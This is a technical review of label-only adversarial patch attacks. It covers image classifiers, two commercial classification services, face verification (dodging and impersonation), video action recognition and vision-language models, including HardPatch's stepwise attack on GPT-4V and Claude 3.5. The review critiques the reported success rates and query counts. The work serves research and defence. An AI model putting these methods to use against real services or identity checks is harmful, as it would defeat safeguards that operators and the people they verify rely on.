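GRAPHITE and SparseEvo work well on single images but do badly when one patch must work on many, even with their patches left at full size. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, GRAPHITE's full-size patches averaged 170 pixels, more than three times the area of HardBeat's, and exceeded 50% success on six pairs. SparseEvo's averaged 95 pixels and did not exceed 50% on any pair.

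Tao and colleagues explain that fooling a classifier on one image takes only a few pixels, and that pixels from a target-class image may not have the same effect on other images. A single-image attack can choose pixels that cover a feature the classifier relies on, or that add to something that already looks a little like the target class. If the object is elsewhere in another image, the same pixels can land on the background. A piece of a photograph also shows the target class's features only as strongly as the photograph does, while HardBeat can exaggerate them.

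SparseEvo's results with different numbers of images fit this explanation. With 10 attack images, it exceeded 10% success on 33 of the 90 pairs, but with 100 images it did so on only 14. HardBeat improved from 35 pairs to 60. However, SparseEvo tests each patch on every image, so the fixed budget of 50,000 queries allowed 5,000 tests with 10 images and only 500 with 100. Some of its decline may be due to this reduction in tests.

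The comparison also can't isolate the effect of starting from a photograph, because these attacks search differently from HardBeat. Starting HardBeat with a square cut from a target-class image would isolate that effect. The researchers tried using a target-class image to guide HardBeat on the pairs where it failed, but report only that the results were not promising.

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, 30 of the 90 pairs never got above 10%, the rate that random guessing among ten labels would give. Tao and colleagues found that in these failures, none of the random changes produced the target label. Every score is then −1, so HardBeat moves away from the average of random noise, with no information about whether the patch is getting closer to the target label.

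The researchers report that even an attack with full access to the model had limited success on these pairs, so the lack of scores may not be the main problem. For some pairs, there may be no 7-by-7 patch that works.

### Two commercial services

Tao and colleagues also tested HardBeat on Microsoft Azure and Clarifai, two services that train classifiers on data that customers upload. They uploaded the SVHN images of house numbers, had each service train a classifier that nobody else was using, and attacked it through the service's normal interface. Azure's classifier was correct on 94.8% of images and Clarifai's on 89.0%.

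The attacker had only 10 images and 240 queries for each patch. The researchers then measured success on each service using ten class pairs, with 100 test images per pair.

| Service | HopSkipJump, average | HardBeat, average | HardBeat, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure | 60% | 74% | 57% to 90% |
| Clarifai | 53% | 74% | 54% to 93% |

HardBeat did better than HopSkipJump on all 20 pairs, so its advantage is probably real. It is harder to believe that 74% is a typical success rate. On the researchers' own SVHN classifiers, HardBeat exceeded 50% on only 33 or 34 of 90 pairs, even with about 200 times as many queries, yet it exceeded 50% on all ten pairs for each service. If a service's ten pairs were a random sample and as difficult as the SVHN pairs, the chance of this would be less than one in 10,000.

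Either the services' classifiers were much easier to fool or the researchers picked easy pairs. The researchers don't explain how they chose the pairs, and all ten Clarifai pairs target the digit 3 or 4. The low query limit also suggests easy pairs, because 240 queries allow at most 24 tests of a patch on all ten images. A search that short can hardly do much more than find a good random patch and adjust it slightly. The test shows that some universal patches can be found with few queries through a commercial interface, but an attacker shouldn't expect 74% on a pair of their own choosing.

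### Since HardBeat

No label-only universal patch attack published between 2024 and 2026 seems to have improved on HardBeat's results for image classifiers. In *BB-Patch*, Kumar, Gupta and Buduru (2024) made universal patches without gradients and reduced a ResNet50 classifier's accuracy on ImageNet from 68% to 34%, but their attack is score-based because it uses the model's probabilities to measure progress. In *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, Ai, Chen and colleagues (2026) attacked models that answer in text. They found that a universal version of their attack needed more queries and was less effective than making a new patch for each image, because the sensitive regions differ from image to image.

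A method used for faint changes may help with the pairs that never start. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) used CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with text, to make a universal change aimed at a chosen class. Starting an existing label-only attack from this change cut the average number of queries on ResNet-50 from 10,522 to 2,350, and half of the attacks succeeded within 12 queries. An attacker could similarly make a first patch on a public model and refine it with HardBeat. If the patch fooled the real classifier on even a few of the 100 images, HardBeat would have a score to work with from the start.

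## How much is lost when confidence scores are withheld

DevoPatch, GRAPHITE and HardBeat all work without confidence scores, but their results don't show how much better an attacker could do with scores. Running the same attack once with scores and once with labels only would measure this directly. Chen and colleagues ran five older score-based patch attacks on ImageNet with labels only, but the results with scores come from other papers, which used other networks and smaller patches. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain.

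### Five attacks that rely on scores

Two of the five attacks use single-coloured rectangles. The Hastings Patch Attack (HPA) moves and reshapes its rectangles at random, favouring changes that improve the scores. The Monochrome Patch Attack (MPA) trains a small neural network, called an agent, to place the rectangles. The agent tries many placements, receives a reward for each and learns to choose those with higher rewards.

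In *PatchAttack*, Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) introduced MPA and the Texture-based Patch Attack (TPA), which fills square patches with textures typical of the target class. To make the textures, they took training photographs of each ImageNet class, masked out the irrelevant regions and recorded which visual features tend to occur together. They sorted these records into 30 groups per class and generated one texture image for each group. An agent then chooses a texture, which piece of it to cut out and where to paste it.

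Adv-watermark (AdvW; Jia and Cao, 2020) pastes a partly transparent logo onto the image. The attacker searches over only three numbers, two for the logo's position and one for its transparency, to find the values that most reduce the model's confidence in the correct label.

Patch-RS is one of the random searches that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022) present in *Sparse-RS*. It starts with a square patch of random, strongly coloured blocks. Each query tests a random change to the patch's pattern or position, and the attacker keeps the change only if the scores improve.

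### The same attacks with less feedback

Patch-RS and TPA are the closest comparison, because Croce and colleagues tested both with access to confidence scores and used the same query budgets as Chen and colleagues, 10,000 for untargeted attacks and 50,000 for targeted ones. Each cell gives the success rate, then the patch area.

| Attack | Goal | With scores, ResNet-50 | With labels only, ResNet-152 |
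|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-RS | Untargeted | 79.5% (area 0.80%) | 55.4% (area 10.05%) |
| Patch-RS | Targeted | 55.6% (area 3.19%) | 0.1% (area 24.12%) |
| TPA | Untargeted | 49.0% (area 0.80%) | 84.8% (area 10.05%) |
| TPA | Targeted | 6.0% (area 3.19%) | 82.0% (area 24.12%) |

Patch-RS did much worse without scores, even though its patches were about 13 times larger in untargeted attacks and 8 times larger in targeted ones. Withholding scores therefore probably hurts the attack more than the table suggests, unless ResNet-152 is much harder to fool than ResNet-50.

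Larger patches are probably why TPA appears to do better without scores. When Yang and colleagues let TPA paste several patches on one image, the version with scores succeeded more than 99% of the time. Its patches covered about 3% of the image in untargeted attacks, with at most 10,000 queries, and about 10% in targeted attacks. The label-only version did worse in both cases, even though its patches covered more of the image.

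Withholding scores also reversed the ranking of the two attacks. In targeted attacks, Patch-RS succeeded nine times as often as TPA when scores were available, but with labels only it almost never succeeded, while TPA usually did. An attack's success with scores is therefore a poor guide to its success without them.

AdvW seems to lose less. With scores, it succeeded on about 60% of images against ResNet-101, using a logo at most a quarter of the image's height and width, or 6.25% of its area. With labels only, it succeeded on 44.7% of images against ResNet-152, with an area of 10.05% and a budget of 10,000 queries. A modest loss makes sense because the attack has only three numbers to find, and even random guesses cover the possibilities fairly well. The budgets may not match, though, since Jia and Cao limited the number of rounds instead of the number of queries.

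With only labels, HPA and MPA, which use single-coloured rectangles, nearly always succeeded in untargeted attacks on ResNet-152, but in targeted attacks with 50,000 queries, HPA never succeeded and MPA succeeded 1.8% of the time. Yang and colleagues found that such patches also do badly in targeted attacks when the attacker sees the scores, because they add nothing that looks like the target class. HPA and MPA would probably have failed in targeted attacks even with scores, so these results aren't evidence of how much is lost by withholding them.

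### Scores made from labels

All five attacks expect a score for each class, so Chen and colleagues made scores out of the labels. They used label smoothing, a technique that normally serves to train classifiers. In its usual form, the class that the model returned gets a score of

1 − ε + ε/K

and every other class gets ε/K, where K is the number of classes. Chen and colleagues set ε to 0.1. With 1,000 classes, the returned label then gets 90.01% and each other label gets 0.01%.

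These numbers contain no more information than the label. In the earlier example with patches A and B, both patched images would get a "toaster" score of 0.01%, so the attacker still couldn't tell which patch is better.

Chen and colleagues cite Ilyas and colleagues as their inspiration, but Ilyas's team used extra queries to count how many noisy copies of an image kept the target label. Label smoothing uses no extra queries, but it also doesn't give the attacker any more help.

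The effect on Patch-RS is drastic. In untargeted attacks, it tries to reduce

L = (score of the correct label) − (highest score of any other label)

and, in the algorithm as Croce and colleagues print it, it accepts a change only if L falls. With smoothed labels, L is 0.9 while the label is correct and −0.9 once it is wrong. No change can lower L unless it makes the whole attack succeed. If Chen and colleagues kept the rule, Patch-RS never moved on from its random starting patch and spent the entire budget on variations of it. The variations also became smaller over time, because Patch-RS is designed to finish with fine adjustments.

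TPA loses its guidance in a similar way. Its agent learns by comparing each reward with a baseline, so if all failed patches earn the same reward, the comparison can't show which ones came closer to succeeding. Until a patch succeeds, TPA does little more than paste random pieces of target-class texture in random places.

MPA keeps some guidance because its reward also depends on the patch area. For untargeted attacks, the reward is

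r = ln(1 − s) − A/σ²

where s is the score of the correct label, A is the patch area and σ controls how strongly the attacker penalises large patches. With smoothed labels, the first term is about −2.3 for a failure and almost 0 for a success. The second term needs no information from the model, so the agent can still learn which successful patches are smaller. DevoPatch relies on the same idea.

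Label smoothing therefore makes Patch-RS and TPA weak baselines. The results show the effect of removing the scores without changing the rest of the attack, but a real attacker who saw only labels would adapt. Even drawing a new patch for each query might improve Patch-RS, since it would explore more than one starting point.

### What the query averages contain

Chen and colleagues seem to count each failed attack at the full query budget when they calculate averages. HPA never succeeded in targeted attacks on ResNet-152, yet its average is 50,000 queries. Patch-RS succeeded on one of 1,000 images and averaged 49,950.3 queries. If the 999 failures used 50,000 queries each, the one success took about 300.

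If this reading is correct, the average number of queries per successful attack is

q = [average − (1 − success rate) × budget] / success rate

For Patch-RS in untargeted attacks on ResNet-152, this gives (4,754 − 0.446 × 10,000) / 0.554, or about 530. The other figures below come from the same calculation and do not appear in Chen and colleagues' paper.

| Attack | ResNet-152 | ViT-B | Mixer-B |
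|---|---|---|---|
| Patch-RS, untargeted | 530 | 860 | 530 |
| AdvW, untargeted | 860 | 1,140 | 680 |
| TPA, untargeted | 1,470 | 1,630 | 1,370 |
| TPA, targeted | 4,400 | 13,500 | 3,900 |

In untargeted attacks, Patch-RS usually succeeds early if it succeeds at all. Its success rate is 55.4%, and its successful attacks take about 530 queries on average. If every query had the same chance of success on every image, that average would be about 4,300. Some images are probably so easy to attack that almost any patch works, while on others no variation of the starting patch works. The variations also shrink as the attack proceeds, which would make late successes rarer.

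By the same calculation, Croce and colleagues' version of Patch-RS with scores needs about 950 queries per success in untargeted attacks and 14,600 in targeted ones. These averages are higher than those for the label-only version because an attacker with scores can keep improving a patch that hasn't worked yet, so they include difficult images that the label-only version never fools.

The TPA query counts are probably too low, because TPA can stop early when its rewards stop improving. In Croce and colleagues' targeted tests on ResNet-50, half of the runs ended within about 34,700 queries, although only 6% succeeded. If failed runs in Chen and colleagues' tests also ended at about 34,700 queries, each targeted success on ResNet-152 took about 7,800 queries instead of 4,400.

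DevoPatch's average counts the queries until the patch reaches its smallest size, long after the attack first succeeds. Chen and colleagues say that DevoPatch needs a tenth as many queries as TPA in targeted attacks on ResNet-152, comparing averages of 1,262 and 12,614. But most of TPA's average comes from its failures, and using 4,400 for TPA instead reduces the gap to a factor of 3.5. Even then, the comparison is between the queries TPA needs to find any successful patch and the queries DevoPatch needs to finish shrinking one.

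### Labels, pictures and patch size

Unlike DevoPatch, Patch-RS relies on scores, has no picture of the target class to copy from, and uses a patch of fixed size. Chen and colleagues' results make it possible to partly separate the effects of these differences.

The patch's texture seems to matter most in targeted attacks. With only labels and the same budget and patch area, TPA succeeded on 82.0% of images against ResNet-152, and Patch-RS on 0.1%. TPA's agent probably had no useful guidance either, so the textures are the most likely explanation for the gap. There is a good chance that the network will classify a large piece of toaster texture as a toaster, but almost no chance that it will do so for a random pattern of coloured blocks.

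The near-total failure of Patch-RS in targeted attacks is a poor measure of what an attacker loses without scores, because much of the loss disappears once the attacker has suitable images. TPA requires 30,000 textures made from ImageNet's training photographs, but DevoPatch needs only one photograph.

Patch size matters more in untargeted attacks. MPA and Patch-RS both work without target-class material, but MPA can choose the size of its rectangles. MPA succeeded on 99.5% of images with patches covering an average of 14.10% of the image, compared with 55.4% for Patch-RS at a fixed 10.05%.

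The fixed sizes also make the comparison unfair to the older attacks. In all six combinations of network and goal, the fixed area matches the smallest whole-pixel square larger than DevoPatch's average patch. On ResNet-152, for example, DevoPatch's untargeted patches cover an average of 10.00% of the image, and the older attacks get a square with sides of 71 pixels, which covers 10.05%. Chen and colleagues count an older attack as a failure if it can't succeed at that size, while DevoPatch can use a larger patch on difficult images and still succeed.

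The ranking could change if the attacks were compared at equal patch area. TPA's targeted patches covered 24.12% of the image and fooled ResNet-152 on 82.0% of images. DevoPatch's patches averaged 23.78%, but if their areas were spread evenly around that average, only about half would be as small as TPA's. The share could be higher if a few very large patches raise the average.

The effect of losing the scores themselves is the hardest part to isolate. Attacks on scattered pixels suggest that it may be modest when the label-only method is good. With scores and 10,000 queries, Croce and colleagues changed 50 pixels per image and made a ResNet-50 misclassify 95.8% of the test images, including any it already misclassified. SparseEvo, using only labels, changed a median of about 40 pixels in untargeted attacks on a ResNet-50. These results are much closer than those of the two versions of Patch-RS,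 although they don't measure the same thing.

Better feedback doesn't always produce a better attack. In the same 50-pixel test, the best attack with full access to the network reached 81.2%, well below Croce and colleagues' random search with scores. An attacker with full access could also have run the random search, so the difference reflects the methods, not the information available. Differences between score-based and label-only attacks may likewise reflect the methods used.

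### Universal patches

HardBeat's tests include three score-based attacks, SPSA, Bandits and Sparse-RS, that Tao and colleagues adapted to use only labels. SPSA and Bandits compare the scores after adding a random change to the patch and after subtracting the same change from it, then use the difference to decide how to update the patch. Bandits also reuses information from earlier steps and neighbouring pixels. Each cell in the table shows how many of the 90 class pairs exceeded 90% success, followed by how many exceeded 50%.

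| Attack, labels only | CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | SVHN, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Bandits | 0 / 3 | 0 / 2 |
| SPSA | 1 / 5 | 1 / 6 |
| Sparse-RS | 3 / 9 | 0 / 4 |
| HardBeat | 7 / 25 | 4 / 34 |

The adapted attacks have more guidance here than Patch-RS had in Chen and colleagues' test, because the attacker can count how many of the 100 images get the target label. This may be why Sparse-RS did slightly better on CIFAR-10 than HopSkipJump, which was designed to use only labels, although HopSkipJump did better on SVHN.

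Tao and colleagues didn't run these attacks with scores on the same classifiers, so their results don't show how much each attack lost without scores. Croce and colleagues used scores to make universal patches on ImageNet. With patches of 50 by 50 pixels, or 4.98% of the image, Patch-RS reached an average success rate of 70.8% over ten target classes on the VGG network. These patches had to work at random positions on images of any other class, which is a harder task than HardBeat's.

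HardBeat covered nearly the same share of the image, but exceeded 50% on only about a third of pairs on the ten-class datasets. This suggests that scores help a great deal with universal patches. However, Croce and colleagues' attack had 2,500-pixel patches and a budget of 100,000 queries, while HardBeat had 49-pixel patches and 50,000 queries. Croce and colleagues also measured each patch on a batch of 30 images. If they counted each batch as one query, their attack used up to three million image evaluations.

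### What an operator gains by hiding scores

*Query-Efficient Hard-Label Black-Box Attack against Vision Transformers* (2024) describes the label-only setting as more secure because it leaks the least information. Withholding scores can't make a model less secure, since an attacker who receives them can ignore them and run a label-only attack. How much security an operator gains by withholding them depends on which attacker the operator is defending against.

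An attacker who runs a score-based attack unchanged may fail, as the targeted results for Patch-RS show. Switching to DevoPatch lets the attacker still succeed, but requires a larger patch. Comparing DevoPatch with TPA in its original form gives the best estimate of how much larger, since both succeed on nearly every image.

| Goal | TPA with scores | DevoPatch, default | DevoPatch, mutation rate of 4 |
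|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | about 3% | 10.00% | 6.91% |
| Targeted | about 10% | 23.78% | 21.22% |

On these figures, hiding the scores forces the attacker to cover two to three times as much of the image. This estimate is rough because the networks differ and TPA can use several patches and draw on its large collection of textures. The gap may also shrink as label-only attacks improve.

A larger patch is a handicap if people look at the images or if the attacker has to attach the patch to an object. It matters much less when a program handles uploads that nobody checks. Hiding scores may not increase the number of queries an attack needs. DevoPatch's label-only targeted attacks used about 1,260 queries, while Patch-RS, which uses scores, needed more than ten times as many per success, though it was searching for a much smaller patch.

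Label-only attacks now need far fewer queries than in 2018, when Ilyas and colleagues' targeted attack needed millions. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021), a survey of 20 attacks, describes a label-only method called SurFree that can work with 500 or fewer. SurFree makes faint, untargeted changes, which are easier than targeted ones, but an operator who hid scores in 2018 because label-only attacks were slow would still have lost much of that protection within three years.

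An attacker can also replace some of the missing information with a model of their own. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (Park, Miller and McLaughlin, 2024) uses a fully accessible model to guide an attack on one that returns only labels. With budgets of 100 and 250 queries, this attack succeeded about five times as often as the methods it was compared with. The attack makes faint changes to the whole image, so the benefit for patches is unknown, but the same approach could help an attacker choose where to place a patch or which photograph to cut it from.

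Suya and colleagues found in 2023 that most services returned a few confidence scores, so many operators would have to change their service to hide them. Services may have changed since then, so operators should check what theirs returns now, including any scores in the raw response that aren't shown on screen.

Returning only the top label's score is a poor compromise, because in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments that score was enough to remove most of the extra queries a label-only attack needs. Hiding scores completely also prevents honest customers from sending uncertain cases to a person or setting their own threshold for accepting a label. Hiding scores seems worthwhile where customers don't need them, but an operator shouldn't rely on it to stop a determined attacker.

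### The experiment that is missing

Mahmood and Rathbun argue that results from different papers are comparable only if the attackers have the same goals, access and limits. By this standard, none of the comparisons above measures exactly what an attacker loses without scores. A proper test would use one network, one set of source images and target classes, and one query budget, and would vary three things:

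- whether the attacker sees scores or only labels
- whether the patch contains free colours or part of a target-class image
- whether the patch has a fixed or variable size

This gives eight versions of the attack. The most useful addition would be DevoPatch with confidence scores. The search could then keep a rectangle that only just lost the target label and try moving it slightly, instead of discarding it. If the final patches were much smaller than the label-only ones, the difference in size would directly measure how much the scores help this attack.

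Starting label-only Patch-RS from a piece of a target-class photograph would show how much of its failure comes from its random starting pattern. The attack would also need a better rule than label smoothing, such as restarting from a new piece or position after a set number of failures. For variable-size patches, researchers should report the share of images fooled within each patch area and number of queries, because a fixed area limit such as 10.05% can favour whichever attack was used to choose it.

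The computation would be manageable. At the speed Chen and colleagues report for DevoPatch, running all eight versions on 1,000 images on one graphics processor would take about two days for untargeted attacks with 10,000 queries each, and about eleven days for targeted attacks with 50,000 each.

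## Face verification, video and vision-language models

Most label-only patch attacks target models that name the object in a single photograph. Researchers have also used them on models that compare two faces, name the action in a video clip or write answers to questions about a picture. The attacker gets different feedback from each kind of model.

### Face verification: one bit per query

A face-verification model takes two photographs and predicts whether they show the same person. It turns each photograph into a list of numbers, computes the cosine similarity of the two lists (how closely they point in the same direction), and outputs "same" if the similarity is above a threshold and "different" otherwise. A label-only attacker sees only this output, which is one bit.

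A face verification model answers only "same" or "different", so each pair of photographs has exactly one wrong answer, and targeted and untargeted attacks are equivalent. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2019) instead distinguishes dodging from impersonation. In a dodging attack, the attacker alters one of two photographs of the same person until the model answers "different". In an impersonation attack, the photographs show different people, and the attacker wants the answer "same". Impersonation is usually harder because the attacker has to look like one particular person, whereas hiding part of a face is often enough to dodge.

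Chen and colleagues ran DevoPatch on three face models, ArcFace, CosFace and FaceNet, all more than 99% accurate on their validation photographs. The attacks used photographs from LFW and CelebA, two collections of pictures of public figures, with 400 pairs for each kind of attack. The models' one-bit answers, match or no match, put DevoPatch at no extra disadvantage, since its targeted attacks on ImageNet already used only one bit per query.

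| Model and photographs | Area, dodging | Queries, dodging | Area, impersonation | Queries, impersonation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, LFW | 11.13% | 1,016 | 12.28% | 960 |
| CosFace, LFW | 7.02% | 1,041 | 11.40% | 1,025 |
| FaceNet, LFW | 6.56% | 1,055 | 12.38% | 1,035 |
| ArcFace, CelebA | 4.71% | 1,043 | 7.48% | 993 |
| CosFace, CelebA | 2.56% | 1,042 | 4.63% | 1,080 |
| FaceNet, CelebA | 3.21% | 1,129 | 7.17% | 1,058 |

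Every attack succeeded, but as on ImageNet, the way the search starts nearly guarantees this, so the patch areas are more informative. The impersonation patches are at most about half the size of DevoPatch's targeted patches on ResNet-152, probably because faces are so alike in layout. Face-recognition software usually crops and aligns photographs so that the eyes, nose and mouth fall in about the same places. DevoPatch can't move the contents of its patch, but when the faces are aligned, a rectangle cut from around one person's eyes lands on the other person's eyes.

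The CelebA patches may also be small because many of the pairs were easy. The Monochrome Patch Attack, which almost never succeeded in targeted attacks on ImageNet, made CosFace match 59.5% of the CelebA impersonation pairs. Its successful patches covered 4.82% of the image on average. A single-color rectangle can't add anyone's facial features, so many of these pairs were probably close to the threshold before the attack. Chen and colleagues set each threshold to give the highest accuracy on the validation photographs. An operator who worries about impostors would set it higher, which would make impersonation harder and dodging easier.

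It is also unclear who would need an impersonation patch. An attacker who has a photograph of the victim and can upload any image could upload that photograph. The patch is useful only if the attacker's own face must also be visible, for example to a guard or a second check. The attacker would then probably have to wear the patch, and it would have to keep working when the view changes, which Chen and colleagues did not test.

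### Two searches with the same photographs

On ImageNet, TPA cut its patches from generated textures and DevoPatch cut its patches from a photograph, so their results reflected both the patch material and the search method. In the face tests, Chen and colleagues gave both methods the same face photographs, which makes these tests the cleanest available comparison of the search methods. The table covers impersonation. Its fourth column is an estimate that again assumes the published averages count each failed attack at the full budget of 50,000 queries.

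| Model and photographs | TPA, success rate | TPA, average queries | TPA, queries per success | DevoPatch, average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, LFW | 52.5% | 27,353 | 6,900 | 960 |
| CosFace, LFW | 56.6% | 25,828 | 7,300 | 1,025 |
| FaceNet, LFW | 76.0% | 16,028 | 5,300 | 1,035 |
| ArcFace, CelebA | 58.5% | 25,030 | 7,300 | 993 |
| CosFace, CelebA | 67.0% | 20,178 | 5,500 | 1,080 |
| FaceNet, CelebA | 71.5% | 19,640 | 7,500 | 1,058 |

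On ArcFace with LFW, DevoPatch succeeded on every pair with an average of 960 queries. TPA succeeded on 52.5% of pairs and averaged 27,353 queries, about 28 times as many. Most of TPA's average comes from failed attacks. When it succeeded, it needed about seven times as many queries as DevoPatch.

The difference in success rates is less convincing than DevoPatch's saving in queries, because patch size could explain the whole difference. As on ImageNet, TPA had to use a fixed square, here 12.76% of the image, while DevoPatch could use larger patches on difficult pairs.

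DevoPatch achieves that saving despite having more patches to choose from. TPA's area on ArcFace matches a 40-by-40 square in a 112-by-112 image. TPA chooses separately which square to cut out and where to paste it. Each choice has 73² = 5,329 options, which gives about 28 million combinations, compared with about 39 million rectangles for DevoPatch. But most of TPA's combinations cover a facial feature with a different one, such as a cheek with an eye, while DevoPatch always covers a feature with the same feature.

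Only 5,329 of TPA's combinations keep the square in its original place. An attacker could try all of them with fewer queries than TPA needs for one success on ArcFace. This would also show exactly how many pairs such a square can fool, a useful baseline for both attacks.

TPA also learns from confidence scores, which weren't available in the face tests. The tests therefore show that DevoPatch's search works much better than TPA's with only predicted labels and aligned faces, but not that evolution is a better search method than reinforcement learning in general.

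### Choosing which frames of a video to patch

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Patch Attacks on Video Recognition*, extend this kind of search to models that name the action in a video clip, such as surfing or billiards. Their attack, spatial-temporal differential evolution (STDE), copies each piece of the patch from the same position in the corresponding frame of a target video, a clip that the model already assigns to the target class.

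STDE keeps a separate rectangle for each frame of a clip, plus a switch that turns the rectangle on or off. A candidate for a 16-frame clip therefore has 64 coordinates and 16 switches, compared with DevoPatch's four numbers. Jiang and colleagues call the frames that are switched on "key frames". Earlier video attacks used the model's scores to look for important frames, for example by hiding one frame at a time, while STDE chooses them as part of the evolution.

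The rectangles change much as in DevoPatch, but the switches follow a different rule:

new key frames = best AND (i OR j)

Here "best" is the set of key frames in the best candidate, and i and j are the sets in two other candidates drawn at random. If best is {1, 2, 5, 9}, i is {1, 5, 7} and j is {5, 9, 12}, the new candidate patches frames 1, 5 and 9. Frame 2 is dropped because it is in neither i nor j.

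This rule can only remove frames, so STDE then flips one randomly chosen switch in untargeted attacks and two in targeted ones. A frame removed by mistake can come back, unlike a pixel in SparseEvo. Jiang and colleagues call the two steps together "temporal difference".

As in DevoPatch, the fitness is infinite if the attack fails. Otherwise it is

g = (number of changed pixels) − λ·I

where I measures how much the patches in different key frames overlap, and λ is 1. Subtracting the overlap favours patches that stay in one place, which Jiang and colleagues expect to carry more information about the target action. It also means that the search doesn't minimise area alone.

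They tested STDE on UCF-101, which has 13,320 clips in 101 classes, and on Kinetics-400, which has 400 classes and about 240,000 training clips. They attacked one clip per class on three models, C3D, Non-local (NL) and TPN, with a limit of 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 50,000 for targeted ones. STDE always succeeded. The last column gives the area for targeted attacks with frame selection switched off.

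| Model and clips | Area, untargeted | Queries, untargeted | Area, targeted | Queries, targeted | Area, targeted, no choice of frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | 4.06% | 2,600 | 18.70% | 2,700 | 24.90% |
| NL, UCF-101 | 0.70% | 2,620 | 9.33% | 2,820 | 12.00% |
| TPN, UCF-101 | 3.64% | 2,730 | 9.41% | 2,850 | 10.90% |
| C3D, Kinetics-400 | 2.06% | 1,800 | 26.10% | 8,310 | 36.30% |
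| NL, Kinetics-400 | 1.03% | 2,783 | 7.02% | 3,751 | 18.40% |
| TPN, Kinetics-400 | 6.14% | 2,798 | 20.00% | 3,677 | 22.10% |

These areas are percentages of the whole clip, so they look smaller than areas given as percentages of a single image. In a 16-frame clip, 0.70% of the pixels is equivalent to 11% of one frame.

In targeted attacks, choosing which frames to patch reduced the patch area by 10% to 28% in five cases and by 62% for NL on Kinetics-400. That last case was the only test with 32 frames instead of 16. Longer clips may have more frames that an attacker can skip, but one case isn't enough to establish this. In untargeted attacks on TPN with UCF-101, choosing frames made the patches slightly larger.

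Jiang and colleagues regard the sparse patches as less perceptible. This is doubtful for human viewers, because a rectangle that appears in a few scattered frames flickers, and flicker attracts attention. The attacker must also know which frames the model will receive. In the tests, the model received 16 or 32 consecutive frames from a random point in the video. If a real service took its own sample after the upload, it could easily miss the patched frames.

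### What the video tests add about scores and searches

The video tests cover the same patch attack on the same models with and without confidence scores, a comparison that is missing for images. The attack, BSCA, disguises its patches as "bullet-screen" comments, the lines of viewers' text that some video sites display over the picture. Jiang and colleagues used it only for untargeted attacks.

| Model and clips | BSCA with scores, success rate | BSCA with labels only, success rate |
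|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | 70.9% | 59.4% |
| NL, UCF-101 | 78.2% | 68.3% |
| TPN, UCF-101 | 82.1% | 65.3% |
| C3D, Kinetics-400 | 90.3% | 81.1% |
| NL, Kinetics-400 | 73.7% | 60.7% |
| TPN, Kinetics-400 | 64.9% | 67.6% |

Without scores, BSCA lost 9 to 17 percentage points in five of the six cases, with patches of nearly the same area. The small gain in the sixth case could easily be chance. These losses are much smaller than those of Patch-RS, perhaps because short lines of text offer far fewer choices than free colours do. They are weak evidence about targeted attacks, where scores probably matter more.

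Jiang and colleagues also used STDE's search to place white comments, so that both attacks made the same kind of patch. On C3D with UCF-101, this version of STDE succeeded on 65.3% of clips with an average of 1,229 queries, compared with 59.4% and 4,821 for label-only BSCA. The difference in success rate is six clips. The roughly fourfold difference in queries may come from how the averages were calculated. STDE's average can't include failed attacks at the full budget of 10,000 queries, because the 34.7% that failed would alone bring it to 3,470. BSCA's average probably does include them, in which case its successful attacks averaged about 1,280 queries, close to STDE's 1,229.

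The comparison with TPA is stronger evidence for STDE's search. TPA again cut its patches from the same target material, but it had a larger area than STDE in nearly every targeted test. On NL with Kinetics-400, TPA's patches covered 18.75% of the clip, almost three times STDE's average, but succeeded on only 51.6% of clips. However, STDE could choose which frames to patch, and TPA was designed for single images.

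### HardPatch and models that answer in sentences

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and answers in text. Ai and colleagues published HardPatch, an attack on such models, online in June 2026. The attack finds the regions of the image that most affect the answer and fills them with noise, so it needs no picture to copy from.

1. **Ranking.** Divide the image into 49 equal regions in a 7-by-7 grid. Blank out one region at a time, ask the question again and measure how much the answer has changed.
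2. **Filling.** Replace the most important region with random noise.
3. **Improving.** Add 200 small random changes to the noise, one at a time. Average the changes that moved the answer in the wanted direction and take a step that way.
4. **Extending.** If 100 steps aren't enough, do the same in the next region on the list, up to four regions.

HardPatch compares two answers by passing both through the text encoder of CLIP, a public model that matches pictures with text, and taking the cosine similarity of the embeddings. A targeted attack stops when the answer's similarity to the wanted text exceeds 0.8, and an untargeted attack stops when its similarity to the original answer falls below 0.6.

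Four regions together cover 8.2% of the image, but altering them may not produce a patch in the usual sense. Ai and colleagues write that they replace the regions with noise, but they also give a limit of 16/255 for most experiments. Such a limit normally means that no colour value may change by more than 16 steps out of 255, which would leave the original content visible. The attack works because of the optimised noise, not because it hides content. On BLIP-2, the noise gave an average similarity of 0.84 to the target text, against 0.46 when the chosen regions were blanked out.

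They tested BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP on classification, captioning and question answering with three image sets. With "Unknown" as the target text, the answers' average similarity to the target was 0.37 to 0.52 for unaltered images and 0.80 to 0.88 for attacked ones. In untargeted attacks, similarity to the original answer fell from 1 to between 0.49 and 0.60. The ranking helps, since attacking regions in random order gave targeted similarities of only 0.67 to 0.74 on MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

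These figures are average similarities, not success rates. Ai and colleagues count a targeted attack as successful only if the answer exactly matches the target text, and we can't tell from an average similarity of 0.84 how often that happened. Because each attack stops soon after passing 0.8, averages slightly above 0.8 mostly reflect the stopping rule. The averages on two commercial models, GPT-4V and Claude 3.5, were 0.76 and 0.77, so many of those attacks must have ended below the threshold. One comparison gives HardPatch an "attack success" of 0.81 with 150 queries, but doesn't name the model, the images or the test for success.

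The query counts are even harder to accept. Ai and colleagues report that an attack typically takes 100 to 300 queries. Ranking the regions takes 49 queries, and a single step with 200 random changes would bring the total to about 250. But at the stated settings, four regions with 100 steps each and 200 changes per step could take 80,000. The paper also gives a running time of 2.4 minutes, enough for about 1,440 queries at the reported 0.1 seconds per query. Either the attack nearly always succeeds within a step or two, or the experiments used smaller settings than the paper states. Until someone reproduces the results, the number of queries HardPatch needs is uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

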